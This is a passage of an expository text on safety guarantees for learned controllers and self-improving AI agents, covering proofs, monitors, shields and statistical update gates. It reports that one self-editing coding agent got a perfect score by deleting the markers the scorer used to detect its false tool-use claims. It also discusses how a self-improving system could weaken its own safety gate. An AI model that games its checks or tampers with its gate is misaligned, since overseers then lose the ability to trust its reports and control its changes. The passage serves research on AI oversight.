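### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

Bound propagation treats the network as a formula and doesn't use any explanation of why it works. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried to shorten proofs by using such an explanation. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read a short list of numbers and output the largest. Running such a model on every possible list gives its exact accuracy, but even with four numbers per list and 64 possible values for each, there are about 17 million lists.

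The model's weights suggest that it gives most of its attention to the largest number in the list and then copies that number to the output. A proof can check this mechanism piece by piece. For each pair of numbers, it bounds how much more attention the larger one receives. It then bounds how much the remaining numbers could disturb the answer. There are only 4,096 pairs, so the proof is much shorter than checking every list. It guarantees a minimum accuracy for the model even if the explanation of the mechanism is partly wrong, though a bad explanation makes that minimum low.

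Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 separately trained models. Shorter proofs tended to give weaker bounds, and a better understanding of the model gave stronger ones. The main difficulty was noise, the many small irregularities in a trained network. These mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up. This was a problem even in one-layer models, and nobody has done anything similar for a large language model. The specification was also unusually easy, because the correct output was the largest number in a list.

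### A monitor and a backup

Engineers can avoid analysing a network by letting a simpler program override it, as the backup controller does in the island grid. Lui Sha called this the Simplex architecture. A complicated controller normally runs the system, and a monitor switches to a simple one before the system reaches a state that the simple one cannot recover from. In 2001, Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

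The difficult part is knowing when to intervene. In 2018 Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues showed how to calculate this for a learning system, using what they called a shield. The calculation treats the controller and its environment as opponents in a game. It starts with all the states that meet the specification and repeatedly removes any state in which every available action might lead outside the set, until no such states remain. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to keep the system within the remaining set.

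For the water tank, the first pass removes nothing. The shield keeps the pump off below 30 cm, turns it on above 94 cm, and lets the learning controller decide in between. If the pump takes two minutes to start, however, any level above 94 cm with the pump off must be removed, because the water could rise 6 cm before the pump starts. The shield can then no longer leave the pump off above 88 cm, since the next reading might be above 94 cm. It therefore signals the pump to start at least two minutes before any overflow could happen, which is just enough time.

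As with the waterworks planner, the guarantee holds whatever the learning controller does, even during training. But it depends on the assumption that the environment model E is correct.

ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, checks E as well. It starts from a proof about a model of the whole system, including its physics, and derives up to three tests from that proof:

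- After each reading, a *model monitor* asks whether the change since the last reading is one that the model allows.
- Before each action, a *controller monitor* asks whether the proof covers that action.
- A *prediction monitor* asks whether the system would stay safe if its surroundings departed from the model by a limited amount before the next reading.

Because the tests come from the proof, passing them means the theorem applies to what the real system has just done, as far as the sensors can detect. In 2018 Brandon Bohrer and colleagues extended the chain of proofs down to the machine code of such a monitor and ran the monitor on a small ground robot.

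### When an aircraft contradicts the model

Collision avoidance shows what these tests can and cannot do. Aviation authorities count it as a near mid-air collision if two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Suppose two are approaching head-on at the same height, and E says that the other one will hold its height. The backup is an order to climb at 25 feet per second, and the pilot takes 5 seconds to respond. If we ignore the time needed to build up the climb, an order given t seconds before they meet produces a separation of 25 × (t − 5) feet. That is at least 100 feet if t is at least 9. A monitor that checks every second could therefore leave the main system alone until 9 seconds remain. (Real systems warn much earlier.)

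Suppose the other aircraft starts to climb at 15 feet per second as the order goes out. Unless the order changes, the other aircraft will have climbed 135 feet and the first aircraft 100 feet when they meet, so they will pass 35 feet apart. But the model monitor detects the climb a second later and can order a descent instead. After another 5-second delay, the first aircraft still has time to descend 75 feet, and they pass 210 feet apart. If the other aircraft starts climbing with only 4 seconds left, no new order can arrive in time to help, and they pass 40 feet apart.

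In both cases, the theorem stopped applying when the other aircraft changed height. After that, the monitor can only choose the response that seems best, unless engineers have prepared a second proof under a wider model. A second proof can be worthwhile, as it is for the water tank, because the pump can handle more than the assumed 30 litres a minute.

In the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, the false assumption was that both crews would follow the collision-avoidance system's advice. The system told one crew to climb and the other to descend, which would have separated the aircraft. But an air traffic controller told the first crew to descend, and they obeyed him. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing 71 people.

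Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues later proved exactly when the vertical advice of ACAS X, a newer system for large aircraft, is safe under stated assumptions about both aircraft. They checked a development version of the system against these conditions and found situations in which its advice did not meet them. The method revealed possible faults in a system that experts had already tested heavily. It worked here because a few heights, speeds and distances are enough to describe the problem.

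An AI agent that works with software and people is a harder case than an aircraft. It often has an easy backup, because it can refuse to act, which an aircraft in flight can't do. But it is hard to build a monitor that detects which actions to refuse, because no instrument measures the safety of an e-mail as an altimeter measures height. Developers mostly judge such systems by testing each version as a whole.

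### Testing changes instead of proving them

In 2025 Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues published the Darwin Gödel Machine, which drops the proof that the original Gödel machine required. It is a coding agent that edits its own program but not the language model it is built around. The system tests each new version on a programming benchmark and archives those that can still edit code. It picks parents for the next versions from the whole archive, including some with mediocre scores, because their descendants may do better. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the problems it was tested on from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, up from 20% at the start.

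No theorem guarantees that any of these changes was an improvement, or even harmless. Zhang and colleagues relied instead on isolating the agent, limiting its running time and recording every change. In one experiment, they asked it to stop falsely claiming to have used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program needed to detect these claims.

A higher score can also hide losses. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, an unreviewed preprint, study agents that change everything except the language model. They worry that a change which fixes failed tasks may spoil tasks that used to work. If Z is the current failure rate, L is what the change adds to the overall score through the failed tasks, and δ is the average change, up or down, on the tasks that used to work, then

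*overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) · δ.*

Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks and a change fixes a quarter of those, so L is 0.10. If the score on the other 60% of tasks moves by at most 0.10 on average, those tasks lower the overall score by at most 0.06, and the agent gains at least 0.04. A gate can estimate these quantities from a sample of tasks, allow for sampling error, and accept the change only if the guaranteed gain is still positive.

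This gate stops working as the agent gets better. An agent that fails only 5% of its tasks can gain at most 0.05, but the same allowance of 0.10 on the other 95% could lower its score by 0.095. Even with perfect measurements, no change can pass the gate once the agent succeeds at about 91% of its tasks. Cai and colleagues avoid this limit by measuring each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the worst case, though confirming gains can take more and more testing as they shrink. They adopt a change if it raises the expected score across users' tasks, so a change that does serious damage on one task in a million could easily qualify.

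### An error budget

A gate that relies on samples will sometimes be wrong, and a self-improving system gives it many opportunities. Suppose a gate accepts a bad update 0.1% of the time, and over its life a system proposes 10,000 bad updates. The chance that the gate rejects them all is

*0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005,*

so at least one bad acceptance is almost certain, and the gate should expect about ten.

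The remedy is to make each test stricter than the last. If the gate allows a 2.5% chance of error on the first test, 1.25% on the second, and half the previous amount on each later test, the chances never add up to more than 5%. The chance of at least one error cannot exceed their sum, even if the result of one test affects which update comes next. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) build a self-improving system around this kind of error budget in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, another unreviewed preprint. By their theorem, if each test keeps to its share of the budget, the chance of *ever* accepting an update that is no improvement stays below the chosen total.

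Halving is simple but soon becomes expensive. Among the alternatives that Wu and colleagues give is to allow 0.05/(k(k + 1)) on test number k, which also adds up to 5% over an unlimited number of tests. They provide a formula for how much evidence is enough. For an update that raises the average score by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a 90% chance of accepting it, the formula gives these figures for the 10,000th test:

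| Error allowed | On test 10,000 | Test tasks that suffice | Chance of any error if all 10,000 updates are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same every time | 1 in 1,000 | 14,000 | Up to 99.995% |
| 0.05/(k(k + 1)) | 1 in 2 billion | 30,000 | At most 5% |
| Half as much each time | Less than 1 in 10^3011 | 5.8 million | At most 5% |

With the slower schedule, lifetime protection costs only about twice as much testing as the flat rate, even at the 10,000th test.

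Experiments gave the method modest support. In one, a system spent 40 rounds adjusting the settings of a program that calculates integrals. A gate that used only eight sample tasks accepted at least one useless or harmful update in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The gate with the error budget accepted none in any run, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. A gate with a flat 5% limit per test also made no errors, and it needed fewer evaluations than the budget gate. In a separate simulation, the budget cut the share of runs with an error from between 3% and 4% to 0.2% or less. Almost all the errors it prevented were acceptances of updates that made no difference, and it also rejected more useful updates.

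Wu and colleagues also tried the gate on an image classifier that retrained itself. The gate accepted the first update, which raised accuracy on separate images from 65% to 77%. It rejected the second, which raised accuracy by 0.4 points on the images used for development but brought no gain on a fresh sample. This is the desired behaviour, but the test was a single run with two decisions.

The gate rules out updates that fail to raise the declared score. Wu and colleagues state that this doesn't limit rare catastrophic losses and cannot make up for a badly chosen objective. The theorem also requires fresh test data, drawn after the candidate is fixed, from a source that the score is meant to represent.

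*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026), also unreviewed, describes a related design. Every change to a coding agent's surrounding program, or to a small add-on that steers its fixed language model, must pass a gate with an overall error budget. On 52 programming problems, the complete system raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one strong model and from 29 to 34 with another. Both the gains and the test are small. Wu and colleagues note that the safety of the whole combination remains unproved.

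### Whether a gate can allow improvement forever

If a gate keeps getting stricter, it may eventually stop accepting anything. Wu and colleagues prove that this happens if the amount of evidence in each test has a fixed limit and the shares of the budget add up to a finite total, because the expected number of acceptances over an infinite life is then finite. But the theorem matters little in practice, because its upper limit on that number has 153 digits when each test has 512 yes-or-no results.

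*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026), also unreviewed, describes a more severe limit. Scrivens asks for a gate that accepts a finite expected number of harmful changes while the expected number of safe changes it accepts grows without limit. The gate is a classifier that judges each proposed change by measuring some of its features. The crucial assumption, called overlap, is that an unsafe change could produce any set of measurements that a safe one could.

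Suppose the gate judges each change by a single score. Safe and unsafe changes both have bell-shaped distributions of scores, and the average for safe changes is one standard deviation higher. Over a million proposals, the developers will tolerate one expected harmful acceptance, so the gate may accept an unsafe change only one time in a million. Its threshold must then be 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average, or 3.75 above the safe average. Even the best possible classifier would therefore accept only about 87 in a million safe changes. Scrivens compares this with a gate based on proof, which accepts no harmful changes and, if it can prove that half of the safe changes are safe, accepts 500,000 in a million.

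Scrivens also proves that if the allowed error falls as 1/n^p at step n, for any p above 1, a classifier accepts only a finite expected number of safe changes over an infinite life. Scrivens acknowledges an exception. If the allowed error falls more slowly, as 1/(n (ln n)²), its total is still finite, and the best classifier may go on accepting safe changes forever, though very rarely.

The calculation holds the quality of the evidence fixed, but developers don't have to. If they could take 23 independent measurements as good as the first, the averages would be about 4.8 standard deviations apart, and the gate could accept half of the safe changes at the same one-in-a-million risk. An error budget that requires more test tasks does essentially the same thing. Scrivens has shown that a gate cannot run for a million steps on weak, easily collected evidence, which is still useful to know because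 developers will be tempted to try it.

The proof-based gate in the comparison is very simple. It starts with one system that somebody has already shown to be safe, with a margin m to spare. If L is an upper limit on how fast behaviour can change as the weights change, then every system within a distance

*r = m / L*

of the first is safe too. The gate accepts a change if the new weights lie inside this ball. The water tank's controller gives an easy example. With a switching level of 60 cm, the water normally stays between 50 and 66 cm, which is at least 30 cm from either limit. Moving the switching level by 1 cm moves that range by 1 cm, so every switching level between 30 and 90 is safe. The ball misses the safe levels from 90 to 94, but it lets nothing unsafe through.

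The ball test escapes the impossibility result because no unsafe system lies inside the ball, so safe and unsafe changes do not overlap there. The difference therefore seems to lie in the overlap assumption. Scrivens presents it as a deep difference between classifying and proving, but the ball test is also a rule that measures a change and then accepts or rejects it, and a classifier that had learned where the ball was would escape too. A gate does far better if somebody has proved that a whole region is safe, however the gate works.

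A system can also accept changes forever without continuing to improve. For example, a tank controller that moves its switching level back and forth between 60 and 61 cm makes infinitely many safe changes but no progress. To make real progress, a system must eventually leave the first ball. Somebody then has to verify a new starting point and measure its margin, the laborious step that the ball was meant to avoid.

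### The experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model

Scrivens also tested the ball in practice in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), an unreviewed companion paper. On small simulated controllers, all 18 kinds of classifier kept accepting some unsafe changes. The ball accepted 500 changes out of 500, all of them safe, but those changes were about thirty times smaller than the ones the classifiers judged. When tested on changes of the same size as the classifiers', the ball accepted none.

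The largest test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7.6 billion weights. Scrivens retrained it for 200 steps, adjusting about 1.3 million extra weights, and counted a version as safe if it passed 10 adversarial prompts. Of the 200 steps, 158 stayed inside the ball and needed no new test. The other 42 went outside it, so Scrivens tested the model on the 10 prompts again, and it passed every time. Training ended 234 ball radii from where it began.

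This shows that the method is fast enough for a large model, but it is little evidence of safety. When Scrivens used 50 prompts instead of 10 in a second run, about three quarters of the steps still passed the ball's check, but the model failed 20 of its 49 tests, and the finished model did not pass. Scrivens concludes that the mechanism works with any definition of safety. The second run also implies that the ten-prompt definition missed a lot.

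The proof also has a gap. Scrivens could calculate a reliable value for L for networks with up to 17,408 weights, but for Qwen, L was an estimate from sampled changes, multiplied by five for caution. If the true value is higher, the ball is too big and may contain unsafe models. Something similar may have happened in a simulation of a robot arm among obstacles, where L was also an estimate. Four of five runs had no errors, but in the fifth the gate accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks.

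### Keeping the system able to learn

All gates that rely on samples assume that good results on a sample mean good results elsewhere. Self-modification can undermine this assumption, because a system that keeps extending what it can represent will eventually find a version that fits any sample by luck. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, proved exactly when the assumption holds. Theirs is the only paper on update gates cited here that has been reviewed (on OpenReview).

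The VC dimension measures the capacity of a family of rules as the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "run the pump above c centimetres" have a VC dimension of 1. For any single reading, some rule of this form runs the pump and another leaves it off, but no such rule runs the pump at 40 cm and leaves it off at 70 cm. More flexible families have higher dimensions and need more data before a rule's good results on a sample are strong evidence that it will do well on new cases.

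Wang and colleagues consider every rule that the system could reach through its own modifications. They prove that, for any given accuracy, a fixed amount of data is enough whatever the data are like if and only if the set of these rules has a finite VC dimension. Keeping each version simple does not guarantee this. If every version could use only one rule, each would have dimension zero, but a system with unlimited versions might still reach a rule for every possible labelling of every sample.

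One proposal is a gate that accepts a new version of the system only if it meets two conditions. The new version must beat the old one on separate validation data by more than a margin τ plus the possible sampling error. It must also stay within a family of limited capacity that the designers chose before seeing those data. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error rate by at least τ, which also limits the number of changes. If a system starts with an error rate of 30%, the best rule in the permitted family has 10%, and τ is one percentage point, the gate can accept at most 20 changes. To go further, the designers must enlarge the family and collect more data.

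"Safe" in this paper means that the system can still learn reliably, not that it is harmless. A system for writing fraudulent e-mails could meet both conditions. The theorem also assumes that the data always come from the same source, which will be false if the system's own actions change its surroundings. The guarantee it concerns covers even the worst possible data. Large neural networks often learn well from far less data than their capacity would seem to require, so a system that loses this guarantee may still perform well. Its developers would then be relying on experience, without a theorem to predict how long that will last.

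The guarantee no longer holds if the system can change the gate. A system that gains by raising its score has an incentive to weaken whichever condition blocks it. Wang and colleagues therefore say that the gate must stay fixed, be enforced from outside, or require every change to itself to preserve the same limit on capacity. They do not claim to have solved the regress that the last option creates. Wu and colleagues likewise keep the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget where the system cannot modify them.
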